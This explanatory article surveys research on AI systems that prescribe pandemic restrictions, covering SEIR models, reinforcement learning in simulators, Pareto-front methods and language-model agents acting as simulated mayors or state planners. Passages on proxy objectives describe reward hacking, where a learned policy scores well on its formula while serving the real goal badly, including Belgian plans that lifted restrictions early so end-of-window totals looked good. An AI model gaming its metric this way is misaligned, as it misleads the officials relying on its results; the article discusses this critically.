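# Using AI to design pandemic containment plans, and how to check them before use

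## What does it mean to have AI design a containment plan?

A containment plan is a rule or schedule for which public-health measures to apply as an epidemic develops, where to apply them, and when to start and stop. A simple plan might close a district's schools once weekly cases pass some threshold and reopen them once cases fall below a lower one. Health officials normally write such plans with advice from epidemiologists. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers have tried using AI to do more of this work. They give a program a simulated epidemic, a list of measures it may apply and a formula for scoring the outcome, and the program searches for the plan with the best score.

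### Detecting, forecasting and prescribing

Two better-known uses of AI in epidemics, detection and forecasting, are easily confused with planning. Detection tools raise an alarm when they find signs of a possible outbreak. Chumachenko, Kaur and Chen (2025), in *Outbreak oracles*, report that the monitoring tool BlueDot flagged unusual clusters of pneumonia in Wuhan days before the World Health Organization (WHO) alerted the public. Forecasting models predict how an outbreak will develop over time. PandemicLLM, published in 2025 by a team from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, combines case records, viral genomes, demographics and data on government measures to predict hospitalisation trends one to three weeks ahead. According to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, it consistently outperformed the models in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's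 forecasting hub.

Only prescription, the task of choosing what to do, produces a containment plan. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026), for example, a language model receives the state of a simulated epidemic every seven days and sets the level of business restrictions for the next week.

Even a good forecasting program cannot design a containment plan without further assumptions. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes forecasts as "conditional extrapolations", which carry observed trends forward on the assumptions built into the model. Suppose a program learns from two years of records in which governments closed schools whenever cases climbed. It may learn to predict more cases whenever schools close, and its forecasts could be excellent. But an official who used it to estimate the effect of closing schools tomorrow might wrongly conclude that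 closing them would increase cases. A planner has to compare what would happen under actions that nobody has yet taken, and past records can settle that comparison only when combined with a theory of cause and effect.

*How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* (Rabiei, Rempala and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main risk in prediction as high accuracy that may not imply causal validity, and the main risk in control and decision-making as a policy that fails because the simulator used to develop it does not match the world.

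Scenario tools are an intermediate case, in which an official proposes a plan and the software estimates its consequences. With a prescribing system, the software generates the plan and the official has to judge it.

### The SEIR model and the reproduction number

A prescribing system needs some model of how an epidemic would respond to restrictions. The standard starting point is the SEIR model, which moves people through four states. They begin as susceptible, become exposed (infected, but not yet able to infect others), then infectious, then recovered. Grimm, Mengel and Schmidt (2021), in *Extensions of the SEIR model for the analysis of tailored social distancing*, write it as four equations, in which S, E, I and R are fractions of the population that add up to one:

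dS/dt = −βIS

dE/dt = βIS − εE

dI/dt = εE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each equation gives the rate at which one group grows or shrinks. The term βIS is the rate of new infections, which is large only when many people are infectious and many are susceptible. The transmission rate β measures how readily the infection passes from infectious to susceptible people. The average person spends 1/ε days in the exposed state and 1/γ days in the infectious state. The recovered group in this simple version also includes the dead.

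The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. (R also conventionally stands for the recovered group, but from here on it means the reproduction number.) If the transmission rate is 0.2 per day and the infectious period is 10 days, each infectious person infects one other every five days, so R is 2. With an exposed period of five days, infections then double about every 12 days.

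As people recover and become immune, R falls in proportion to the susceptible fraction. In this example it reaches 1 when half the population is no longer susceptible, and after that the epidemic shrinks by itself. Containment means getting R below 1 without waiting for immunity to build up.

Now add a restriction level u that runs from 0 (normal life) to 1 (full restriction), and suppose that full restriction cuts transmission by 80%. Early in the epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible,

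R = 2 × (1 − 0.8u).

Setting R to 1 gives 0.8u = 0.5, so u = 0.625. The epidemic grows below this level of restriction and shrinks above it. Full restriction brings R down to 0.4, and infections then halve roughly every 15 days.

A restriction level of 0.625 holds R at 1, which keeps the number of infectious people constant. That is a success if a country has a hundred infectious people, but if it has a million, hospitals may stay full for months. A plan therefore has to set when to tighten and relax restrictions, as well as how strict they should be.

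The equations also include a delay between a restriction and a fall in the number of infectious people. The transmission rate β appears in the first two equations but not the third, so a restriction cuts new infections at once, but people already in the exposed state go on becoming infectious. In the worked example, the number of infectious people keeps rising for about three days after full restriction begins. Reported cases lag further, because people wait before seeking a test and laboratories take time to return results.

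### From the equations to a plan

A government can close schools, limit gatherings, restrict travel or order infected people to isolate, but it cannot set u directly. These measures are called non-pharmaceutical interventions because they slow the spread of a disease without drugs or vaccines. If a plan calls for a u of 0.625, which here means cutting transmission by half, someone has to estimate which combination of measures would achieve that, and the plan can be no better than that estimate.

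An agent-based model follows individual simulated people and their contacts, whereas an SEIR model tracks only totals. Closing schools in an agent-based model removes the contacts pupils have in classrooms, and R falls by however much those contacts contributed to it, so the model doesn't need a single β for the planner to lower. This allows finer measures than a single restriction level, but it requires much more computing and many more assumptions about how people behave. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies, of which six used SEIR-type models, six used agent-based models and one mixed them. The agent-based simulations ranged from 500 people to more than 10 million.

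The program produces a policy, in the technical sense of a function that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. For the worked example, a policy might be "full restriction while more than 1% of people are infectious, 0.625 between 0.1% and 1%, no restriction below that". In most of this research, the program finds its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error inside the simulator.

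Trial and error needs a score, and the reward function is the formula that calculates it. In the example, it could subtract *a* points for every new infection and *b* points for every day of full restriction, with proportionately less for partial restriction. The best policy depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If *b* is tiny relative to *a*, the best policy restricts hard until almost nobody is infectious, and if *b* is huge, it never restricts at all. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a lockdown study whose reward function gave a weight of 1.0 to each day of lockdown in a region, 1.0 to each infected person and 2.5 to each death. Another government might defend quite different weights, and would get a different plan from the same program.

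Such a formula is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for something people care about but can't measure as easily. In the example, u stands in for lost wages, missed schooling and months of loneliness. The formula assigns the same penalty to a level of 0.625 whether the burden falls on office workers with laptops or on market traders with no savings. A program optimises only the formula, not the purpose behind it, so it can score well while serving that purpose badly. This failure is known as reward hacking.

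### Why people want it, and why the stakes are unusual

The most obvious reason to use AI is the number of options. Liu and colleagues describe a study with nine measures, from school closure to international travel controls, each set at one of four levels of strictness. That gives 262,144 possible settings for a single week, and over ten weekly decisions the number of possible schedules has 55 digits. A committee that compares five or six options may well miss a better one, although the 55-digit figure exaggerates the difficulty, because many of the schedules are near-duplicates and a sensible committee can ignore most of them.

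A second reason is that case counts lag behind infections. An official who reacts to this week's count will tend to tighten and relax restrictions too late. A program trained on thousands of simulated epidemics can in principle learn to act before the count changes.

Planning is also harder across several regions, because one region's inaction can undo its neighbour's efforts. One of the studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review simulated pandemic influenza in Great Britain, with school closures as the only measure. A joint policy for 11 closely linked districts in Cornwall and Devon produced fewer infections than 11 policies learned separately, but the simulation did not include politics between the districts. Liu and colleagues list incompatible data systems, conflicting interests and privacy among the practical obstacles to coordination, and a better algorithm would not remove them.

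Slowness is another problem. *EpiPlanAgent* (2025), which presents a system for drafting epidemic response plans with language models, describes the planning process as vulnerable to delays when an outbreak is moving fast. In the worked example, taking two weeks to agree on a plan multiplies the number of infections by about 2.2.

The same case for automation could be made in many fields. Containment is unusual because the plan acts on a whole population at once, most of whom had no say in it, and because nobody can rehearse it on them. A drug company can test a compound on volunteers before selling it, but a government cannot run the same epidemic twice in the same country, with and without the plan. Bolshov and Chumachenko justify training in simulators on the grounds that real-world experiments would be impractical or unethical.

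The measures themselves also do harm. Lockdown and widespread quarantine suspend economic activity and take away people's freedom of movement, which liberal states otherwise restrict only with strong justification. Grimm and colleagues cite forecasts that the first month of lockdown alone would cost Germany between 4% and 7% of its annual output, or roughly 150 to 260 billion euros. In their own simulations, they also found sharp trade-offs between keeping deaths low, preventing the health system from being overloaded and ending the epidemic quickly. So a plan can do harm by being too loose, which lets more people die, or too strict, which confines millions of people for little benefit.

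### Where things stand in late 2026

Systems that prescribe containment measures are still mostly at the research stage. Bolshov and Chumachenko searched four databases in December 2025 and found 512 records, but only thirteen studies met their criteria, including three found through reference lists. They included only studies that applied deep reinforcement learning to non-pharmaceutical interventions, so the count understates the size of the field. The studies report that learned policies did better than the alternatives, which included fixed rules and imitations of what governments had done. But the comparisons were simulated, and in one study the alternative was a policy that chose at random. The reviewers call for researchers to validate learned policies on future events as a step towards real-world use.

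Some learning systems have been used in practice for narrower tasks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Greece used one at 40 border entry points to allocate scarce tests by choosing which arriving travellers to test.

Official programmes focus mostly on detection. In October 2026 WHO (2026) launched a new five-year strategy for its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin, with the goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand emerging health threats within 24 hours. The launch announcement, which allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026) reproduces, lists five priority initiatives, none of which is a programme for drawing up containment plans. One initiative, the most clearly reliant on AI, scans thousands of public sources each day for signs of an outbreak, and more than 125 member states use it. The others cover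 the genetic sequencing of pathogens, a network of over 2,000 experts in modelling and data science, support for national surveillance, and secure systems for sharing and analysing data.

The hub comes closest to one in a separate project. WHO's *Decision Support Simulator for Pandemics and Epidemics* describes an AI-powered platform, now an advanced prototype, that will let officials explore scenarios and assess the effects of possible measures. The first prototype dates from early 2025, and by October WHO (2025) was inviting more users to help turn it into a proof of concept. This is a scenario tool in the sense above, although WHO also expects it to help identify effective measures, which is a step towards prescription. DAEDALUS Explore, which the Jameel Institute launched in Singapore, is a similar tool. MedTech Spectrum's *Jameel Institute Launches Pandemic Preparedness Decision-Making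 Tool DAEDALUS Explore in Singapore* quotes a health ministry economist on the need to weigh health outcomes against economic costs and livelihoods. Officials make that judgement themselves, using information from such tools.

Poorer countries are further from using AI to design containment plans. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (2026) reports limited evidence of real-world AI use in the health systems of low- and middle-income countries, where missing data, poor connectivity and cost are barriers.

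## How does a learning algorithm find a restriction policy in a simulator?

Reinforcement learning repeats the same loop many thousands of times. The program observes the simulated epidemic and chooses a restriction, the simulator calculates what happens next, and the reward function scores the result. The program then adjusts its policy so that choices followed by high scores become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example in unusual detail. Its open-source simulator, PandemicSimulator, is small by later standards, but researchers have continued to use it, including for experiments on reward hacking.

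### A town of 1,000 people

The simulated town has 300 homes, five offices, a school, a hospital with room for ten patients, and a few shops and hair salons. Each resident has an age, a level of health risk and a routine. Children go to school and adults go to work on weekdays, and most people shop once a week and get a haircut once a month. The simulator moves them hour by hour.

Infection spreads when residents meet. Each infectious person has a spread rate, which is the chance of infecting a susceptible person they meet in a given hour. It averages 0.03 but varies between people. If someone meets infectious people with spread rates a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in the course of a day, their chance of catching the disease that day is

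1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

At the average rate, ten such meetings carry about a 26% chance of infection (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Without restrictions, the whole town catches the disease, and infections peak around day 25.

Many of the simulator's parameters are guesses. The team lists "our best guess" as the source for how often people meet in shops, homes and offices. They fitted the model to real data by adjusting the average spread rate until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden, where restrictions were light. They searched values between 0.01 and 0.03 and settled on 0.03, the top of the range, so a higher value might have fitted better. The team presents this as a demonstration that the simulator can be fitted to data, and says that anyone using it for real decisions would have to fit it properly.

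### What the program sees, does and is scored on

The program plays the part of the government but has no access to the true number of infections. Each day the simulator tests 2% of residents without symptoms, 30% of those with symptoms and everyone who is critically ill. The program receives the overall test results, the number of people in hospital and the current level of restriction. As in a real epidemic, the test and hospital figures understate infections and arrive late.

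It can then move one step up or down a ladder of five stages, or stay where it is.

| Stage | Main measures | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay at home, better hygiene, gatherings of 50 at most | 0.013 |
| 2 | Masks, 30% less contact, gatherings of 25 at most, schools and hair salons shut | 0.035 |
| 3 | As stage 2, with 50% less contact and no gatherings | 0.065 |
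| 4 | As stage 3, with 70% less contact, offices and non-food shops shut | 0.100 |

The penalties come from the reward function, which scores each day as

r = −0.4 × max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 × (s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in s|

where n is the number of critically ill people, C is the hospital's capacity and s is the stage. The last term discourages frequent changes. With 15 critical patients and ten places, the hospital is 50% over capacity and the first term costs 0.2, as much as two days at stage 4.

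The formula doesn't include infections or deaths. Ten critical patients incur the same penalty as none, because the team wanted to keep the hospital within capacity while leaving the economy as open as possible. The team calls the scale of penalties for the five stages arbitrary and says that real policymakers would need to replace it with actual economic costs.

### How the trial and error works

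The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, trains two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, which takes in the observed figures and gives a probability to each of the three possible moves. The critic estimates how much reward will follow each move, counting each later day slightly less, so that a penalty 30 days away counts about three-quarters as much as the same penalty today.

After each simulated day, the algorithm corrects the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic's estimate for staying at stage 2 was −1.0. The day's penalty is only 0.035, but the hospital is filling up, and the critic's estimate for the town's new position is −1.5. With a discount of 0.99 per day, a better estimate for yesterday's move is −0.035 + 0.99 × (−1.5) = −1.52, so the algorithm lowers the old estimate slightly towards that figure. Over many simulated epidemics, these corrections carry the penalty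 for an overflowing hospital back to the estimates for decisions made weeks earlier. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts the actor to favour moves with high estimates, with a small bonus for variety so that the actor doesn't settle on one pattern of moves too soon.

During training, the critic receives the true number of infections, which makes its estimates more accurate. The finished policy uses only the actor, which never receives this number, so a real government would have all the information the policy needs. Each simulated epidemic lasts 120 days, after which the town is reset. Training took about a million steps and converged in roughly four hours on a single processor core.

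### The policy it found

Kompella and colleagues wrote five plans for comparison. Three go straight to stage 4 for 30 days once ten people are infected, then return to stage 0 either at once, in five-day steps or in ten-day steps. The other two imitate the early government measures in Sweden and Italy. The ten-day version had the fewest deaths, although a second wave followed as soon as it reached stage 0.

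The learned policy beat that plan on every measure the team compared, averaged over 30 simulated epidemics. It kept the town at stage 2, with schools still shut, until the risk of a large second wave had passed. It also switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 around day 40, which would be hard to carry out in a real town. Limiting it to one decision every three days made little difference to its score, and limiting it to one a week lowered the score slightly. The policy worked about as well in a town of 10,000 people, without retraining.

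So the loop can find a good policy for this simulator. It is less clear that anyone needs a neural network to do so, because the hand-written plans used for comparison follow a fixed script once they start and don't tighten restrictions again when cases rise. A threshold rule that a health department could write on one page would have been a harder test. Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, did include rules based on case counts when they simulated COVID-19 in Chinese cities. Some of those rules came close to the optimised policies, though the optimised ones offered a wider choice of trade-offs.

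### Thirteen studies compared

PandemicSimulator is one of the thirteen studies that Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed, and it is typical in several ways. Eight of the thirteen give the program a single menu of three to six restriction levels. A short menu makes learning easier but rules out some plans in advance. No stage in PandemicSimulator closes offices while schools stay open, so the program could not test whether that works better.

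Eleven of the studies balance the severity of the epidemic against the social or economic harm of restrictions. Five of those, including PandemicSimulator, simply penalize stricter measures. The other six try to estimate the harm, for example from reduced movement or lost work, but the reviewers found that such estimates seldom rest on real economic data. The remaining two studies reward only suppression of the epidemic. One controls school closures in Great Britain and the other controls contacts in an artificial network, and both set a fixed budget for restrictions. Without the budget, the best-scoring plan would be to restrict as much as possible all the time.

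Changing the weights in the reward can reverse the plan. One of the reviewed studies, by Zhang and colleagues, scored plans on health, the economy and psychological strain. When the researchers gave priority to either health or the economy, the program chose strict lockdowns until infections had fallen to a safe level. When they gave priority to psychological strain, it chose minimal restrictions.

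A single day's figures don't show whether an epidemic is growing, so five of the thirteen studies gave the program some memory of earlier days. In one of them, which simulated King County in the United States and Beijing, 20 days of history worked better than five or 40. The resulting policy ended the simulated King County epidemic in 41 days with six days of lockdown, while the rival plans took 118 to 141 days. That wide gap reflects the choice of rival plans and the simulator's assumptions as much as the learning.

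The British school-closure study provides better evidence that the learning works. The researchers removed the randomness from their model so that they could try every possible closure schedule for a single district and find the best one. In ten districts, the learned policies came close to the best schedule. This shows that the algorithm can find a good plan for a given simulator, but not that the simulator is right.

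The studies provide little evidence on that second point. Twelve of the thirteen tied their simulators to real data, but some used careful statistical fitting while others did little more than choose realistic starting numbers. Only two tested their predictions on data they had not used for fitting. Eleven reported a sensitivity analysis, meaning they changed some assumptions and looked at the effect. In several cases, including PandemicSimulator's, the analysis showed how the epidemic changed but not whether the learned policy still worked.

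Bolshov and Chumachenko say that few of the studies they reviewed reported uncertainty, but they give no count. Wan and colleagues were an exception, publishing ranges around their predictions, which were off by 18% on average in cross-validation. The reviewers also found no method designed to guard against the worst case rather than improve the average. *Neetyabhas* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier work and builds uncertainty into two standard learning algorithms.

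The review's search terms favoured agent-based models, so it probably missed studies that used only SEIR-type models, and it didn't grade the quality of the studies it found. The field has also advanced since the review. *EpiWorld* (2026) compares a newer system with reinforcement-learning planners from 2022 and 2023, which it retrains inside a world model, a simulator learned from data.

### Keeping the goals separate

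A reward function that adds up different kinds of harm needs a weight for each, and someone has to choose the weights before training, without having seen the options. Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* that the PandemicSimulator researchers tuned theirs by hand. One of the thirteen reviewed studies automates this step with a formula that shifts the weight between hospital strain and lost movement as conditions change.

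Multi-objective learning keeps a separate score for each goal and returns a set of plans to choose from later. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Removing every dominated plan leaves the Pareto front, where any plan that does better than another on one goal does worse on at least one other.

Running an ordinary algorithm many times with different weights gives part of this set, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose there are three possible plans:

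- Plan A leads to 2,000 deaths and costs €60 billion.
- Plan B leads to 22,000 deaths and costs €45 billion.
- Plan C leads to 42,000 deaths and costs €10 billion.

None of the policies A, B and C dominates another. But B scores better than A only if the formula's weight on a death is below €750,000, and better than C only if that weight is above €1.75 million. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum will never select B, even though a government might reasonably prefer it. Liu and colleagues warn about this kind of limitation in their survey of the field.

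*EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Hejblum and colleagues, 2021) tests several methods on the same problem. It simulates the Paris region, with about 12 million people, using an extended SEIR model fitted to French data. Every week for a year, the program decides whether to impose a partial lockdown. Each policy gets two scores, one for deaths and one for economic output lost through illness, death and lockdown.

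The first method is a Deep Q-Network, which has no separate actor and takes the move with the highest estimated value. The team trained about 20 of these, each with a different weight. They also trained a single network that takes the weight as an input, and an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of policies and makes new ones from the best. The best method depended on the number of deaths. Below 1,000 deaths, the separately trained networks saved around €20 billion compared with the evolutionary algorithm. Above 25,000 deaths, the evolutionary algorithm did best, by €10–15 billion.

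The plan at one end breaks the first wave and then imposes lockdowns of a week or two whenever they are needed. In a sample run, it led to 6,023 deaths and cost €59.5 billion. The plan at the other end lets the first wave grow before stopping it with a single lockdown of a few weeks. In its sample run, it led to 41,216 deaths and cost €13.1 billion. Going by those two runs, the first plan costs about €1.3 million more than the second for each extra death it avoids. This figure is rough because each run simulates a slightly different epidemic.

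Small changes in the weight on the economy could have large effects. A network trained with a weight of 0.55 used repeated lockdowns, and one trained with 0.65 used none. Colas and colleagues also report that policies in the middle of the front, which average between 1,000 and 50,000 deaths, usually lead to either few deaths or very many, depending on the epidemic. An official who picks a plan averaging 20,000 deaths may therefore see far fewer or far more.

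The team built a website where users can move sliders to change the weight, or set a limit on deaths or economic losses, and see a new simulated year. They refuse to recommend a weight, and write that optimisation algorithms should never replace decision-makers where lives are at stake.

### Asking for an outcome

Reymond and colleagues applied a different design to Belgium's exit from its first lockdown, in May 2020. The user sets targets for hospital admissions and for social contacts lost by the end of the summer, and a single network sets the level of work, school and leisure contacts each week to try to meet them. The algorithm records the result of each series of actions it tries, and trains the network on the best of them until the network can reproduce the actions that go with a given result.

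The resulting plans almost completely dominated a set of 100 fixed restriction levels, in some cases avoiding more than 20,000 hospital admissions for the same loss of contact. Fixed levels are a weak baseline, though, because they can't adjust as the epidemic changes.

Some of the plans also had a flaw that didn't show up in their scores. They lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over, and infections were rising again when the simulation stopped at the end of August. Few of the newly infected people had reached hospital by then, so the totals looked good. The network also found plans with similar totals that did not end with infections rising, but someone would have had to look at the weekly curves to tell the two kinds apart.

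*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) used the same kind of network to reduce infections, deaths and economic disruption. The program sets the strength of closures, quarantine and vaccination from 0 to 10 in a scaled-down, 50-day simulation of the UK. When set to balance the three goals, it kept all three measures below 3. When set to suppress infections quickly, it started with strong measures and relaxed them as cases fell. When set to prioritize the economy, it used no measures, and infections and deaths were several times higher.

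That last plan shouldn't be on the front. The formula for economic disruption counts closures and quarantine but not vaccination. A plan that vaccinated at full strength and did nothing else would have had the same disruption score as doing nothing and should have infected fewer people, so it dominates doing nothing. The network had only approximated the front, and a user who trusted the label "Pareto-optimal" would have missed the better plan. The units of economic disruption are also not tied to real costs, and the paper recommends the tool for comparing strategies, not for predicting case numbers.

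All of these systems leave people to choose a plan from the set, and the researchers have already decided which goals the set covers. The Belgian model measures social burden by counting missed contacts, whether with a colleague or a grandparent. The French model counts lost output, so it leaves out a child's missed year of school. Researchers could add more goals, but the number of plans on the front can grow exponentially with the number of goals, which would give an official far more to compare.

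## How do language-model agents draw up containment plans?

Researchers can ask a large language model for a containment plan straight away, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text, some of it about epidemics. They describe the situation and the goal in a prompt, using ordinary words, and the model replies with proposed measures and a few sentences of reasons. A reinforcement-learning program, by contrast, starts with no knowledge of epidemics and must first learn a policy from thousands of simulated ones.

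A language model acts as an agent when it plans containment through repeated decisions, each based on updated case numbers. It produces only text, so a separate epidemic model is needed to simulate the effects of its decisions. A program puts the latest case numbers into the prompt, the agent chooses measures for the next week or more, and the epidemic model simulates the outbreak under those measures. The resulting case numbers go into the next prompt.

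### Goals stated in words

A prompt can include harms such as loneliness or missed schooling in an agent's goal without anyone having to measure them, whereas a reward function needs a number for every harm it counts. Officials can read the prompt, and editing a sentence changes the goal without retraining the agent.

A language-model agent still has to trade one harm against another. If it closes half a city's businesses when cases reach 500 a day, it has implicitly weighed the harm of closure against the harm of more infections. Critics can look up this weighting in a reward function and object to it, but when the agent works from a prompt, the weighting depends on how the model interprets the words. It may therefore change from one model to another, or when someone rewords a sentence without intending to change its meaning.

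Three systems from 2026 use language-model agents to draw up containment plans. The agent in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* plays the mayor of a single city. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each US state its own agent. *EpiWorld* also plans state by state, but it tests proposals in a world model learned from data.

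| System | What the agent decides | Goal | Epidemic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agents as Policymakers* | Level of business restrictions, 0–100% | Balance public health with economic stability, keeping the city open by default | SEIR model |
| Shi and colleagues | When travellers from other states arrive | Slow the spread of disease in the agent's own state | Extended SEIR model fitted to US data |
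| *EpiWorld* | Up to 13 kinds of measure | Reduce hospitalisations, within public-health rules | Neural network |

Only the mayor's goal mentions the economy. All three teams judge the plans by counting infections, deaths or hospitalisations, and none estimates the economic cost of the restrictions. So a system can be given a broad goal in its prompt and still get good results because it is scored on only a few outcomes.

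### A simulated mayor

The mayor's city has a million people. Its epidemic closely matches the earlier worked example, with the same starting R of 2 and the same effect of restrictions, but the exposed period is four days instead of five, and transmission varies randomly from day to day.

The researchers built two versions of this world. In the simpler one, people change their behaviour only when the mayor makes them. In the other, they also grow cautious as cases rise, which multiplies transmission by

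1/(1 + 0.0005C)

where C is the recent number of daily cases. At 2,000 cases a day this factor is one half, enough to bring R from 2 down to 1 without any restrictions.

The agent is GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt casts it as Jennifer, a pragmatic elected mayor in her late forties whose guiding principle is that "the default stance should be to keep the city open." Each week the prompt supplies last week's cases, the current restriction level and five remembered weeks, which the program draws at random with a preference for recent ones. The agent forecasts next week's cases without restrictions, chooses a level, forecasts again and gives its reasons in a sentence or two. In the published example, the agent keeps the city open after one reported case, on the grounds that even a small shutdown would have an unnecessary economic cost.

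The prompt also seems to contain a units mistake. For scale, it includes the average number of flu cases per week, which is 700. The figure for the epidemic is a daily average, but it is worded as the week's total. An agent that took both figures at face value would think the epidemic was a seventh of its true size compared with flu. Every version of the mayor received the same wording, so the mistake doesn't explain the differences between them, but it may have made all of them slower to act.

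The researchers tried two ways to improve the mayor's decisions. One was to add a paragraph to the prompt explaining that infections lead to more infections, that the number of susceptible people eventually falls, and that stronger shutdowns reduce future infections at an economic cost. In the second world, the paragraph also described how people relax when cases fall. The other was to give the model the same prompt ten times and average the ten restriction levels. They ran each set-up ten times and compared total cases over a year with those under a single mayor without the added paragraph.

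| Change to the mayor | Simpler world | World where people react |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on epidemics | About a third fewer cases | About a third fewer |
| Average of ten agents | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Both | About half as many | About a third fewer |

The mayor who received the paragraph acted earlier and more firmly, even though it added no data and didn't change the goal. The people who built the simulator wrote the paragraph, and it described the simulator accurately. Advisers in a real outbreak would be less sure of the facts, and the researchers didn't test what happens when the paragraph is wrong.

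The harm from averaging is more surprising, because averaging usually reduces random error. The team suggests that one agent who lifts all restrictions can pull down the average. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single mayor can make the same mistake with no other decisions to offset it. The team's analysis of the decisions suggests that inertia also plays a part. With other conditions equal, ten extra percentage points of restriction last week were associated with about five extra points this week. An average that is too low therefore becomes the starting point for all ten agents' next decisions. Averaging also can't correct an error that all ten share, such as a reluctance to close the city that comes from the prompt.

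The same analysis found that, for a given number of current cases, the agent tended to choose weaker restrictions when the earlier weeks in its memory had higher case counts. The team interprets this as the agent getting used to high numbers. A human mayor might do the same, but it is a questionable trait in a planning tool.

The program averages the ten restriction levels but keeps only one agent's written reasons, so those reasons might support a level quite different from the one in force.

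These results don't show whether the better-informed mayor struck a better balance. In the simpler world, the paragraph led to stronger suppression for longer, which presumably cost businesses more. The evidence from the second world is somewhat better. Cases there fell by a third while the average reduction in transmission hardly changed, which suggests that better timing caused much of the drop. In both worlds, the mayor received perfect case counts without delay and faced no courts, elections or uncooperative neighbours.

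### One agent for each state

In the main experiment by Shi and colleagues, an agent can change when people travel into its state, but not how many do. If 80,000 people would have arrived from a neighbouring state over eight weeks, at 10,000 a week, the agent might admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth. The agents exchange messages about expected trends and planned measures before they settle on a schedule.

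Each agent's prompt includes the number of people in each disease state and the past 21 days of travel. It also includes the actual average daily travel over the coming weeks, which no government would have known in advance.

The first test covered Arizona, Mississippi, New Mexico, Texas and Virginia from April to December 2020. The agents' plan re-timed travel in six-week blocks. Under this plan, total infections were 25.7% lower than the real-world baseline and deaths were 34.0% lower. The plan slowed the epidemic but left R above one. It did better than a set of expert-designed travel rules, while a random plan did worse than the baseline.

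The abstract gives different totals, 39.0% fewer infections and 27.0% fewer deaths, which appear to come from a second test with 20 states. Weighting that test's state-by-state rates by population gives reductions of about 39% and 26% for the version that re-timed travel in eight-week blocks. The abstract's largest single-state reductions, 63.7% for infections and 40.1% for deaths, come from the five-state test, although the body of the paper gives the largest reduction in deaths as 40.8%, for Virginia.

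The baseline is a bigger problem. The paper describes it as observed outcomes, meaning the cases and deaths that states recorded in 2020, but the results for the agents' plans come from the simulator. If the simulator underestimates cases, the shortfall counts as a benefit of the plan. The simulator's fit was loose in places. Its curves explained 65.5% of the variation in Arizona's recorded cases and 56.1% of that in New Mexico's deaths. A fairer baseline would be the same simulator run with the actual travel pattern, so that any error in the model affected both results.

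The 20-state results suggest that this matters. In Alabama, average daily cases per 100,000 people fell from 25 to between 8 and 10 whether the agents re-timed travel over four weeks, re-timed it over eight, restricted arrivals from one state at a time or only screened them. Such different measures are unlikely to work equally well, but a simulator that predicted too few cases for Alabama would produce this pattern.

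Results for the same state also differed widely between the two tests. In the five-state test, infections fell by only about 10% in Arizona, while Mississippi and Texas improved much more. In the 20-state test with eight-week blocks, average daily cases fell by 66% in Arizona, 13% in Mississippi and 15% in Texas. Some change is expected because the tests used different block lengths and numbers of connected states, but a governor would still have two very different estimates of how much the system would help Arizona.

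In the five-state test, the random plan ran in the same simulator as the agents' plan and did worse than the recorded outcomes. This is some evidence in the agents' favour, because it shows that the simulator doesn't make every plan look good. The agents' lead over the random and expert plans is therefore more convincing than their lead over the recorded outcomes. But none of the comparison plans uses the same agents without the messages, so the paper doesn't measure the benefit of coordination, its main theme.

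The team also let each agent halve arrivals from one chosen state for two weeks at a time. Travellers who were turned away went to other states. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. Each agent's goal was to slow spread in its own state, and its prompt included a warning that diverted travellers might go elsewhere. The diversion stopped when all the agents happened to restrict the same state, but they didn't always do so.

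The paper's longer-range projection of 47–53% fewer infections 180 days later deserves little weight. It extends the average daily increase over the final 14 days in a straight line, but epidemics rarely grow linearly for six months.

### A learned simulator with rules and lessons

The world model in *EpiWorld* is a neural network trained to predict next week's cases, hospitalisations and deaths in each state from recent data and the measures in force. The agent proposes measures, the world model predicts their outcome, and the system uses these predictions to help improve its later proposals.

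Three kinds of stored knowledge guide the agent:

- **Protocol constraints** are fixed rules based on guidance from bodies such as WHO. They limit how strict the measures can be at each stage of an epidemic.
- **Surveillance tools** estimate quantities such as R and the likely number of deaths.
- **Lessons** record how different kinds of state responded in earlier simulated runs. One lesson, drawn from California and New York, is that dense, socially vulnerable states need stricter measures than others to get the same effect.

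After each batch of runs, a second program reviews the results and adds or revises lessons. Each lesson needs evidence from at least two states. Lessons can adjust the surveillance tools' estimates but can't loosen the protocol constraints.

The main result is a 59.3% cut in hospitalisations over eight weeks of the Omicron wave in early 2022. This would bring them down from 406 per 100,000 people, under the measures states actually used, to about 165. The best reinforcement-learning planner achieved a 37.5% cut, and the language model without tools or lessons achieved 46.0%.

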